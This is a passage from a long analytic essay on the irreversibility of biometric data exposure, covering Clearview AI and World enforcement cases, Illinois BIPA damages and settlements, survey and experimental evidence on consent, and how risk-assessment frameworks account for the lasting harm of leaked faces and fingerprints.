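Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs from public websites and computes an embedding for each face. A customer who searches with a stranger's photograph gets other pictures of that person and links to where the pictures appeared. The results can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics or religion, as Judge Hamilton (2026) explains in the US appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI*.

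The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't shown that it had complied, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. There is no public sign that it has paid any of these fines or carried out the deletions. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe. The Czech journalist Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), describes the case as a test of Europe's enforcement powers that is going badly so far.

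Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI more than £7.5 million in 2022 and served it with an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). On 19 October 2026, more than four years after the notice, the Court of Appeal began a hearing, scheduled for three days, on whether the Commissioner had the power to issue it. Much depends on whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain or only its customers do. According to Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, Clearview also argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law. The charity replies that only the states themselves can claim that protection.

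Clearview argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This may be partly because a photograph doesn't show where its subject lives, a point the company also made to Canadian regulators. To delete only British residents' photographs, Clearview would first have to identify those residents, which is the activity the regulators object to.

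Opting out has a similar problem because Clearview keeps collecting pictures. It will add a deleted face again when it collects a new photograph of that person, unless it keeps a template to recognise and block the face. A company that keeps collecting pictures therefore can't reliably both delete everything it holds about a person and avoid adding her again.

Limits on access have worked better than deletion orders. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois act, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. According to Hamilton, its only customers since then have been US government agencies and their contractors. The faces are still in the database, but members of the public, including stalkers, can no longer simply buy a search.

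### Splitting iris codes among several parties

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises so that each person can enrol only once, and has given many of them cryptocurrency in return. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervises World for the EU, ordered it to delete some iris codes that it had collected without a sufficient legal basis, and to give users a proper way to have their data erased. World appealed.

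In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days, under the supervision of the country's data protection commissioner. The judge found that the project had not properly assessed the risks and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent.

Erasure conflicts with World's aim of enrolling each person only once. If World deletes someone's iris code, that person can enrol again as a new person, and anything it keeps to prevent this is a record of their iris in some form. In 2024 World tried to get round this by replacing its database of complete codes with a system that splits each code into shares held by several separate parties.

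The simplest form of the technique works as follows. Three parties store the bit 1 as the numbers 417, 268 and 316. The first two are random, and the third makes the total 1,001, which counts as 1 once the parties drop the thousands. Any two of the numbers reveal nothing, because the missing one could be anything. To compare codes a and b, the parties count the bits that differ:

Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ − 2aᵢbᵢ)

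Each party can do the additions on its own shares, but the multiplications require the parties to exchange disguised numbers. They learn the result of the comparison without assembling either code.

Splitting data into shares held by different parties makes deletion more effective. If every share is needed and one party destroys its own, the remaining shares are useless, including any that a thief has already taken, as long as nobody has copied the destroyed ones. The parties can also refresh their shares by adding random numbers that sum to zero, such as 50, 20 and −70. A share stolen before the refresh can't be combined with shares stolen afterwards. Some versions keep working when one party drops out, so deletion by a single party isn't enough in those versions.

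However, the parties together can still check whether a particular iris is enrolled, as the system is designed to do. World maintains that its split codes are anonymous, which would put them outside EU data protection law and its right to erasure. In a different case in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can trace it to someone and not for one that can't. This may support World's claim for a party that holds only one share, but less so for whoever controls the whole system.

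### Damages in Illinois

A court can order the collector of a fingerprint to pay damages, even though it can't undo the collection. Under the Illinois act, a person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are greater. The fixed sums are the same whether the operator deleted the template the next day or lost it to a thief.

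In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case against White Castle that every scan gives rise to a new claim under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The company said this could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the act in August 2024 so that a person can recover at most once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026) that the change also applies to cases already pending. Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 finger scans, worth up to $7.5 million at $5,000 each. He can now recover at most $5,000 in fixed damages.

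The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Union Pacific v. Clay Seventh Circuit* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose 100 employees clock in and out by fingerprint. A year of scans could cost the firm $96 million to $480 million under the old rule and $200,000 to $1 million under the new one.

The new rule also fits the lasting harm better, because the first scan exposes the fingerprint and the 1,500th adds almost nothing to what a thief could steal. But the sum still doesn't depend on how long or how securely the operator keeps the template.

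In the first case to reach a jury verdict under the act, the jury had already counted one violation per person. It found that the railway BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, and at $5,000 each the judgment came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages because the White Castle decision had made clear that the amount is discretionary, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis. BNSF then settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 a person before legal fees.

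### How negotiators set the larger sums

Most large cases end in a settlement, and the amount depends on the strength of the legal claims and what the defendant can afford.

| Case | Sum | What shaped it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois | $650 million | Negotiation under the Illinois act | Settled; roughly $400 for each person who claimed |
| Google, Illinois | $100 million | Negotiation under the Illinois act | Settled in 2022 |
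| Clearview, nationwide | 23% stake, about $52 million | What the company could afford | Approval cancelled in July 2026 |
| Meta, Texas | $1.4 billion | Penalties of up to $25,000 a violation | Settled in July 2024, payable over five years |
| Google, Texas | $1.375 billion | Also covered location tracking and private browsing | Settled in May 2025 |

Under the Clearview settlement, people in the database would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company when it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or claim 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The stake was worth an estimated $52 million, based on a January 2024 valuation. The mediator attested that Clearview couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

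Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The district judge explained the ratio by the strength of each state's laws, though a face is equally permanent in every state.

The deal didn't require Clearview to delete anything or change its business. A coalition of states called this unfair and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Public Citizen, the consumer group behind the appeal, argued that people would gain only if Clearview prospered, and so would have to endorse the activity they were suing over.

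Hamilton's court accepted the stake and the lack of an injunction, partly because the nationwide claims were speculative and a trial might have bankrupted the company. But it cancelled the approval because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The case is back with the district court, and any new settlement may differ substantially.

Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric law, so the money went to the state and not to the people whose faces were involved. Facebook had announced the deletion of its templates almost three years before the Texas settlement, so the $1.4 billion worked as a penalty and a warning to others. The Google settlement combined several privacy claims, so nobody can tell how much of it was for faces and voices.

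### The objection that nobody was hurt

Businesses object that Illinois's biometric privacy act punishes conduct that injured nobody. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed people to sue over a violation without showing that anyone had stolen or misused their data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023) counted nearly 2,000 lawsuits in five years and called the act a windfall for plaintiffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says technical violations could put small firms without compliance departments out of business. A paper by the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform contrasts privacy claims with older lawsuits over trampled crops or a stolen painting, where the loss was obvious, and argues that regulators would often enforce privacy laws better than private lawsuits do.

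The Illinois Supreme Court held that losing control of one's biometric privacy is itself a "real and significant" injury, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules No Actual Harm Needed to File Suit* recounts. The OPM case also showed that people can rarely trace misuse to a particular database, so requiring proof of harm from misuse would defeat the claims of many people who had suffered it. Fixed damages can also compensate people for a risk that nobody can observe.

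The size of the sum is harder to defend. An award of $1,000 matches the expected loss if collection carries, for example, a 1% chance of a harm worth $100,000. That amount seems high for a fingerprint time clock that stores only revocable templates, and could be far too low for a woman whose violent former partner uses her face to find her new home.

The amendment has partly answered the objection. The law firm Duane Morris counted 107 new lawsuits between January and September 2025, compared with 427 in all of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* (2025). But very large claims are still possible when a service has millions of users. Apple faces a suit over its Photos app, which computes 128 numbers for each face. In August, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reported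 a potential liability of $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million violations.

*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the judge refused to end the case but removed one of its three groups of plaintiffs. The judge also held that face data in Apple's cloud counts as Apple's under the act even though it is encrypted. If Apple has no key to that data, a thief who copied its servers couldn't read the templates either, yet the fixed damages would be the same as for templates stored without protection.

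## Surveys and experiments on how people weigh permanent exposure

The Illinois act lets a company collect a fingerprint if the person agrees in writing, and EU law makes a similar exception for explicit consent. But the fingerprint may still be usable decades later, when the company has closed and the person has forgotten signing up. Consent can justify such a long-lasting risk only if people have a real choice and consider how long the risk lasts. Surveys provide fairly good evidence on whether people have a real choice. The evidence on whether they consider the duration comes from a few small experiments, none of which used a face or a fingerprint.

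### How willing people are

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 1,504 adults in March 2026 for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026). The sample came from a randomly recruited panel, which makes it more trustworthy than most online polls. The table shows the share who felt comfortable with various uses of their biometrics.

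| Use | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone and other personal devices | 55% | 61% |
| Domestic flights | 55% | 50% |
| Work or study | 45% | 39% |
| Business services | 36% | 27% |
| Entering entertainment venues | 33% | 26% |
| Shops recognising customers to recommend products | 19% | 11% |
| Shopping centres targeting advertisements | 17% | 9% |

Phones and other personal devices are the only uses in the table that have become more acceptable, though comfort with gambling venues using biometrics to spot people who have barred themselves also rose, from 45% to 50%. A phone usually stores the template only on the device, so people may be right to treat it differently. UT CID's *Biometrics Report* (2020), from the identity research centre at the University of Texas, suggests that people may not think of giving a fingerprint to their phone as giving it to an organisation. In that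 survey, 58% of respondents were very comfortable providing a fingerprint, more than for any other trait.

Of the Australians surveyed, 71% considered collecting biometrics excessive in most situations, whoever collects them. Only 13% trusted businesses with biometric information, down from 24% in 2023, while 70% trusted border security with it. According to GRC Report's *Australian Privacy Commissioner Revises Retail Facial Recognition Guidance*, 45% called facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks, up from 27%.

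Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of over 2,000 voters commissioned by Australian retailers, 86% believed that facial recognition would help police identify and prosecute offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition*. When OAIC asked people how they felt about shops using their biometrics to exclude customers for past behaviour, 39% were comfortable. These answers are compatible because someone can think a camera works and still not want to be on it. Almost three quarters of respondents to a 2024 survey by Monash University and the Australian National University knew little about the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops*.

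Americans, by contrast, may be growing more accepting of facial recognition. The polling company Morning Consult titled its results *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025), though it added that many still question how secure their data is.

### Agreeing without much choice

The Identity Theft Resource Center surveyed 1,177 US adults in August 2024, and 87% had been asked for a biometric to verify their identity in the past year. Biometric Update's *Expansion of biometric tech demands trust before adoption, survey finds* reports that 63% had serious concerns and 91% provided the biometric. If both figures describe the same people, at least 54% provided it despite serious concerns. Respondents were split on whether biometrics should be banned, with 39% in favour and 36% against. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported that only 35% trusted companies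 to protect the data. The centre promotes biometric checks as a defence against identity fraud, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition.

The 91% figure does not show that people accept the risk. Someone who needs a bank account may have no other way to open one. In the Australian survey, 68% felt that consenting to the use of their data is rarely or never a real choice, and 52% accepted sharing because they might otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities. The survey also found that 69% always or often agree to privacy policies without reading most of them. Few of these people would see a warning about permanence deep in a policy, and many who did would still click "agree".

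### Telling people that a disclosure is permanent

In three studies, Peer and Acquisti (2016), *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information*, tested something close to an operator telling people, just before they decide, that disclosure is permanent. They told some people that they could later revise the personal information they gave, told others that they could not, and compared both groups with a control group. The first study consisted of three experiments with different intervals between the original disclosure and the revision.

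As expected, people who learned that their disclosure was final revealed less than the control group, but so did people who learned that they could change it. The other two studies found that this happened because people took any mention of reversibility as a sign that the information was sensitive.

This result is odd in decision theory, where being able to undo a step makes it more attractive. Generous return policies, for example, do increase purchases. The warning made people more careful, but the result therefore doesn't show that they weigh permanence. They seem to react to any mention of the subject.

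If the finding carries over to biometrics, advertising revocable templates may put customers off, so a company that pays for them could enrol fewer people than a competitor that stores raw embeddings and says nothing. Requiring every operator to state whether it can cancel its templates would remove the competitor's advantage, but it might also reduce enrolment everywhere, including in reasonable systems. I expect the effect would fade once people had seen the same notice many times, but Peer and Acquisti did not test this.

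### What people do after a breach notice

*Disclosure of personal information under risk of privacy* reports an experiment in which participants took a test and could then sell personal information. Some were told that a data breach had happened, which made those who scored below the median more sensitive about their data. Telling participants that no breach had happened had no effect. This suggests people react to a breach when the data could embarrass them. A fingerprint does not reflect badly on anyone, so it is unclear whether a notice about fingerprints would change behaviour at all.

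In the 2026 survey, 38% of Australians had learned from an organisation in the past year that a breach involved their information. Of those, 77% reported some harm, most often an increase in scams and spam (62%). Financial or credit fraud affected 16%, and 12% had to replace a key identity document such as a passport, which is not possible with a face. About 1% reported family violence and another 1% physical harm or intimidation. Each of these two groups was only about six people, who may have been wrong about the cause, but such harms seldom appear in fraud statistics. The question covered all breaches, not just biometric ones.

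Just over half of all respondents had a concern about how an organisation handled their information but never raised it, most often because they thought it would make no difference. Of the few who did complain (173 people), 9% got a result that satisfied them. Low take-up of remedies, such as the 13% who used the free monitoring after the OPM breach, is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind being exposed.

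### Do people care little, or can they not judge?

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of people were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% gave their name and address for a loyalty card.

One reading is that people's behaviour shows what they really want. The judge and economist Richard Posner argued in 1981 that there was no solid reason to doubt that people can give private information its proper weight, which he thought was often slight. In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, Acquisti (2023) replies that Posner mistook privacy for concealment, when it is closer to control over who learns what. Acquisti's example is HIV patients who refuse electronic medical records because they can't trust how others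 will use the records, but who might share more if they had better protection.

Prices don't clearly show how much people value privacy either. Cofone cites an experiment in which people wanted over five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is typically about three. If a company takes face data by default and charges for privacy, people will appear to value that data far less than if the company has to buy it.

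Cofone thinks people can't judge a harm when they don't know how likely it is. The argument starts with rewards. If a payment V promised in t years has a known risk λ per year of disappearing, it is worth V × e^(−λt). If λ is unknown, a person has to average over its possible values, and the result looks like impatience.

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be sound, in which case it always pays, or shaky, in which case it has a 50% chance of failing each year. The chance that it still exists is 75% after one year, 56% after three years and 53% after four. A promise of $125 in a year is worth $94, so it makes sense to take $100 now instead. But $125 in four years is worth $66, while $100 in three years is worth only $56, so someone can switch to preferring the larger, later payment without any failure of self-control.

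Cofone's argument is weakest where it moves from rewards to harms. People have good reason to value a payment less if they doubt it will arrive, but not knowing how likely a harm is doesn't make it small, and a cautious person might give it more weight. To explain why people disclose anyway, Cofone has to add that they downplay harms they find vague or hard to picture. Downplaying a fingerprint leak in 2045 sounds plausible, but it is closer to a bias than to a rational response.

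#### Paying a dollar to wait

Cofone tested the theory on 357 Americans, who could choose between two Starbucks vouchers. If they chose the larger one, a website would publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or a week later, after an email with more details about the website. Everyone received the voucher on the same schedule, whenever they chose. Under the theory, people who fear temptation would pay to commit early to the smaller, private voucher, and people who face uncertainty would pay to wait.

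| Group | Private voucher now | Disclose now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control ($5 or $7 at either time) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, but in the direct comparison, 17 people (14%) paid to wait and 12 (10%) paid to commit, a difference that could easily be chance. The jump to 61% is much larger, but those people got an extra dollar for answering an email a week later, and anyone who only wanted the dollar would have done the same. The results count against the idea that temptation explains most disclosure, since so few people paid to bind themselves. They are weak evidence about lifelong risks because Cofone deliberately chose information that could do no real harm.

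Other experiments show that people's choices depend on which information is prominent. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, argues that neither true preference nor ignorance fully explains why people make inconsistent privacy choices. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, participants took a personality test and could then sell the results, with real consequences. When it was obvious that the buyer could profit by reselling the data, fewer people sold, and those who did wanted more money. Worry about more people seeing the data didn't explain this. Some of Everalbum's users might have objected to the sale of software trained on their photographs even if they were certain it would cause no harm.

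On either reading, a single agreement is a poor basis for decades of risk. If Posner is right, people's choices deserve respect, but those choices cover only the risks they knew of at the time. If Cofone is right, the law should ensure that people are better informed and can change their minds, and he sees the right to erasure as a way to do that. Erasure works well while the operator has the only copy, but once a thief has the photograph, the person can still withdraw consent but cannot replace their face. *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape* (2026) points out that most research concerns the first decision to disclose, so less is known about how people respond when a company later asks whether to keep or delete their data.

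### Estimating risk from a burglary game

Stated choices can also help estimate how well safeguards work. In *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis*, Ohki, Abe and colleagues (2024) asked 600 Japanese adults to imagine a game in which they break into a shop and open a safe with a biometric lock. They had ten attempts, and lost if a camera or a member of staff spotted them. Participants saw nine pairs of shops and picked the shop in each pair where they thought they were more likely to win. In conjoint analysis, researchers use choices like these between packages of features to estimate how much each feature matters.

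| Safeguard | Fall in the odds of picking that shop |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate ten times lower | 37% |
| Surveillance camera | 29% |
| One step more crowded (empty, normal, crowded) | 16% |
| Staff present | 9%, borderline significance |
| Friends or family might come in | 5%, not significant |

Ohki and colleagues turn these results into α, the share of attempts that come from attackers. It is 1 when a shop has no safeguards and 0 when it has all of them at full strength. They combine α with the chance of a false match in a database of 10,000 people:

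risk = 0.5 × α × P(stranger accepted) + 0.5 × (1 − α) × P(user taken for another user)

A system that accepts one stranger in 1,000 scores 0.211 in a shop with every other safeguard, while one that accepts one in 10,000 scores 0.293 in a shop with none (lower is better). They conclude that other safeguards can make up for a less accurate matcher.

That comparison is fragile because the score of 0.293 appears to rest on an approximation that treats a false match as certain, when the exact formula gives 63%. The exact figure lowers the score to about 0.185, and the more accurate matcher then comes out ahead. The values of α are also an index rather than a measured rate, since no real shop is visited only by burglars. Ohki and colleagues acknowledge that a game may not reflect what people would do in reality, and the participants were judging how to win, not whether they would commit a crime.

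The ranking also changes once a thief has a copy of somebody's fingerprint. Lowering the false acceptance rate, which mattered most to participants, does little against a good copy, but a camera or an attentive shop assistant could still catch the person using it.

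## How risk assessments should count irrevocability

The formula Ohki and colleagues drew from their burglary game covers a single attempt to open a safe. It has no term for how long a stolen fingerprint keeps working. Most official methods for assessing AI systems have the same gap. They cover whether a harm can be undone, but seldom how long someone could go on misusing leaked data. Without this, an assessment would treat a leaked face much like a leaked password, which can be changed.

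### What current methods do with irreversible harm

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) addresses the subject most explicitly. It is voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later.

Assessors rate each possible harm on four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long the effects last. Reversibility is how far those people could be restored to "their pre-impact situation or equivalent". Probability is how likely the harm is. Scale, scope and reversibility are rated separately but together make up severity. The guidance lets each organisation choose whether to combine the ratings by formula, matrix or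 written rules.

Assessors also have to consider how much effort each person would need to undo the harm. A well-paid surgeon whose palm print leaks can hire a lawyer and change banks, while a cleaner on a temporary contract may be unable to do either. If waiting would make a harm harder to repair, the organisation has a reason to deal with it early. A hospital that has lost fingerprint templates, for example, should cancel them before anyone tries to use them.

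Article 7 of the EU's AI Act sets out 11 criteria for legislators rather than operators. The European Commission weighs them when it considers adding a use of AI to the act's list of high-risk systems. One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so almost every candidate will get the same answer on the reversibility criterion. That criterion therefore can't distinguish a system that stores passwords from one that stores faces. The criterion on the nature of the data does this better, since it gives particular weight to special categories such as biometric data. The Commission also has to consider the system's benefits, so irreversible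 harm is one factor to weigh and does not by itself bar a system.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept the 11 criteria unchanged but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. EU data protection law applies in the meantime, but a shop could install a face recognition system in 2026 and run it for years without meeting the new obligations, and the photographs it collected would remain useful to a thief even longer.

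EU data protection law requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. *PIA, les bases de connaissances* (2018), a reference catalogue for privacy impact assessments from the French data protection authority (CNIL), provides a severity scale for this. At level 1, people suffer a few annoyances at most. At level 2, they can overcome the consequences despite some difficulty, and at level 3 they should be able to, but with serious difficulty. Level 4 covers consequences that may be irremediable and that people might never overcome. The scale therefore includes irreversible harm in severity, but only in the general description of level 4.

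The examples make the scale harder to apply to a leaked face. A *feeling* of irremediable harm to one's privacy is at level 3, while kidnapping and murder are at level 4. An assessor would choose 3 if thinking mainly of distress, but 4 if thinking of a violent former partner. CNIL lets assessors raise the level when people are easier to identify from the data, which would apply to most biometrics. But its table of data types puts biometrics in the same row as bank details, which a bank can replace.

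CNIL rates likelihood separately, by how hard a theft would be. Papers in a room with a badge reader and a door code are level 1, and papers in a public lobby are level 4. No level mentions a period of time, so papers kept in the same room for a week or for 20 years get the same rating. The catalogue has separate advice on limiting how long organisations keep data. The omnibus lets operators reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some of them, so a rating that ignores time could end up in both.

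*A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) gives product reviewers a more specific tool. The team, all at Google, studied 37 real and fictional products and drew up 22 risk factors, each with a lower-risk and a higher-risk choice. They rate keeping a permanent record as riskier than deleting data almost immediately, partly because "stable identifiers are more risky than non-stable identifiers". They also rate matching on a server as riskier than matching on the user's device, and building a new biometric database as riskier than using an existing one.

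The framework lists permanence as a separate factor but does not score it. It also lists revocability, but this refers to credentials such as a digital driving licence, not to the holder's body. When a choice is higher-risk, reviewers must look for alternatives, and they may end up changing or cancelling the product. The team found the framework helpful in ten product reviews at Google but did not compare it with another method.

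| Method | How irreversible harm counts | Where time comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Separate rating within severity | Duration of the effects, under scope |
| European Union, high-risk criteria | One of 11 criteria, with nearly the same answer every time | Not mentioned |
| CNIL | Part of severity, mostly at the top level | Separate advice on how long to keep data |
| Woodruff and colleagues | Separate factor for permanent records, without a score | Permanent or short-lived record |

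None of the four bars a project solely because its harm would be irreversible. The Council of Europe comes closest by letting assessors stop a project that is incompatible with human rights.

### Two lengths of time

Risk assessments often multiply likelihood by severity, as rated on the day of the assessment. For biometric data, this leaves out how long the operator will keep the data and how long a thief could use it.

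Suppose that the chance of a leak is λ in any one year, and that the operator keeps the templates for T years. If the chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others,

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − λ)^T

A 1% yearly chance becomes 5% over five years and 18% over 20. An assessor who writes "1%, unlikely" is describing only the first year. Someone who enrols at 25 and works in the same place until 45 faces the 18% chance.

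The other period starts when the data leak. Let D be the number of years for which the stolen data stay useful, and m the chance per year that someone misuses a given person's record. The expected number of misuses per stolen record is then m × D. A stolen password may be useful for 0.1 years, or about five weeks, until its owner changes it. Assume that a stolen face is useful for 40 years. If thieves misuse both at a rate of 1% a year, the expected number of misuses is

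password: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

face: 0.01 × 40 = 0.4

The face leak is 400 times worse, but the two leaks look identical for the first five weeks, so an assessment covering only that period would give them the same score.

The 40-year figure is an assumption that goes far beyond the evidence. The longest gap in the mugshot study was 16 years, and using that instead would make the face 160 times worse. For a child the figure might be smaller still.

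### When thieves prefer passwords

The assumption of equal misuse is hard to defend. Criminals can try millions of stolen passwords automatically, whereas using someone's face takes work and often means getting past liveness detection. Without that assumption, the comparison is

face ÷ password = 400 × (yearly misuse of faces ÷ yearly misuse of passwords)

The two leaks are equally harmful if thieves misuse faces at 1/400 of the yearly rate for passwords. For example, if thieves use 2% of stolen passwords within the five weeks, a yearly rate of about 20%, the matching rate for faces is 1 in 2,000 a year.

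The OPM breach provides a rough check, though for fingerprints. At 1 in 2,000 a year, the 5.6 million people whose prints leaked would have suffered about 28,000 misuses in ten years. If investigators traced one case in 1,000 to the breach, as in the earlier calculation, about 28 would have come to light, but none has. So those fingerprints have probably caused less fraud per record than stolen passwords usually do. This is weak evidence of what ordinary criminals would do with stolen prints, since whoever took the OPM files was probably not after money.

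The rate of misuse may also change over the 40 years. If thieves lose interest and the rate falls by about 40% a year, a stolen face is only about 20 times worse than a stolen password. If better software makes old photographs more useful and the rate grows by 5% a year, it is about 1,300 times worse. Both calculations start from the same rate on the day of the theft.

The useful life D also depends on the harm, so each harm needs its own figure. For impersonation, D ends when the services that accept the face stop accepting it or start requiring something else as well. A bank could make that change within days of learning about a leak. For unmasking, D lasts as long as software can match the face. An assessor who enters 40 years for every harm will overstate the risk of fraud, and one who enters a few weeks because the bank can respond quickly will miss the danger to someone in hiding.

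### A phone, a hospital and a shop

Three systems show how much difference this makes. The numbers are invented, and each serious incident counts as one, whether it is a fraud, an unmasking or a false accusation.

The first system is face unlock on the phones of 5,000 people. Each phone keeps its owner's template in a protected chip. Every year thieves steal one phone in 100 and get past the face check on one in 500 of those, which makes 0.1 incidents a year. The thief gets into the phone but, assuming the chip is not breached, doesn't obtain the template.

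In the second, a hospital keeps the fingerprints of its 5,000 staff on a central server so that they can open drug cabinets and record their working hours. It deletes each person's fingerprints when they leave. The chance of a leak is 1% a year. After a leak, one member of staff in 1,000 suffers a serious misuse each year for 40 years.

The third is a shop that compares every visitor's face with photographs of 200 suspected thieves. With 500 visitors a day and one false match per million comparisons, the software raises about 36 false alerts a year. Suppose staff recognise all but one as false, so they wrongly search or accuse one customer a year. The shop's photographs can also leak, and the chances of a leak and of misuse are the same as for the hospital's fingerprints.

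For the hospital, the expected harm within a year of a possible leak is 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.001 = 0.05. Counting all 40 years gives 2. If the hospital runs the system for 20 years, the chance of a leak rises to 18%, and the total is

0.18 × 5,000 × 0.001 × 40 = 36

| System | Harm within a year | All harm caused by one year of operation | All harm caused by 20 years of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face unlock on phones | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
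| Hospital fingerprint store | 0.05 | 2 | 36 |
| Shop watchlist | 1 | 1.1 | 21 |

Over a single year, the hospital's system looks the safest of the three and the shop's looks by far the worst. When the assessment also covers the years after a leak, the hospital's system is the worst. The phones' risk stays low because no single theft can expose everybody. Most of the shop's harm comes from mistakes that end when it turns the cameras off, but fingerprints leaked from the hospital can keep causing harm after it scraps the scanners.

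Some parts of this ranking are more certain than others. The hospital's store is worse than the phones if stolen fingerprints stay useful for a little over two years, which seems very likely. It is worse than the shop's watchlist only if the fingerprints stay useful for about 24 years, twice the span that Yoon and Jain measured. If misuse were ten times rarer, the hospital's total would be 3.6, well below the shop's and not much above the phones'.

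The shop also shows that a brief harm can be irreversible. If a guard searches an innocent customer in front of her neighbours, the search takes ten minutes but can't be undone. An assessor who counted only years would rate this harm too low, so the severity of each incident needs its own estimate. Shoppers also have no practical way to opt out if every shop nearby has cameras, whereas the hospital could offer its staff a badge. The EU's criteria for high-risk systems also include whether people can opt out.

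The law classifies these systems differently. Recital 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes from "biometric identification" any system whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity so that someone can unlock a device, use a service or enter premises. The shop's watchlist therefore counts as identification, but the phones do not, and neither does the hospital's store as long as staff use their fingerprints only to confirm who they are. This distinction depends on what a system does from day to day, so it is closer to the first column of the table than to the last. It makes sense for surveillance, but it groups the hospital's store, which holds the most dangerous file, with the phones, which have no file.

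The framework for digital identification immediately distinguishes those two, because the hospital matches on a server, keeps a permanent record and uses fingerprints where a badge might be enough. For the shop, Woodruff and colleagues would ask reviewers to consider other factors, such as surveillance of a broad population, harm from misidentification and lack of consent.

### An order of safeguards

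The hospital's total is a product of five things:

harm = people on file × chance of a leak × yearly misuse × useful years × harm per misuse

Each safeguard reduces at least one of them. The best ones work against both impersonation and unmasking and don't depend on what thieves will be able to do decades from now. Prevention therefore comes first, in line with the theorem that neither review nor the ability to undo can replace it. The Council of Europe similarly recommends avoiding a harm first, then mitigating it, then restoring people to their earlier position, and only then compensating them.

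It is safer not to collect the biometric, because nobody can steal a file that does not exist. The Council of Europe's assessors start with "zero questions", one of which is whether existing technologies or processes could solve the problem better. For refugee camps that use iris scans to hand out food and cash, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that a code might work well enough. They also argue that when the benefit is small, such as greeting guests by name, even a minor risk seems unwarranted.

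**The print can stay on the person's device.** The phone or card checks the fingerprint and sends the server only a cryptographic proof, as NIST prefers. Suppose the hospital gave its 5,000 staff cards that store and match the print. If staff lose 1% of the cards each year and one finder in 100 extracts the print, 10 prints leak over 20 years. The central store would leak about 910 on average, because it has an 18% chance of losing all of them. With the cards, the hospital's total falls from 36 incidents to 0.4.

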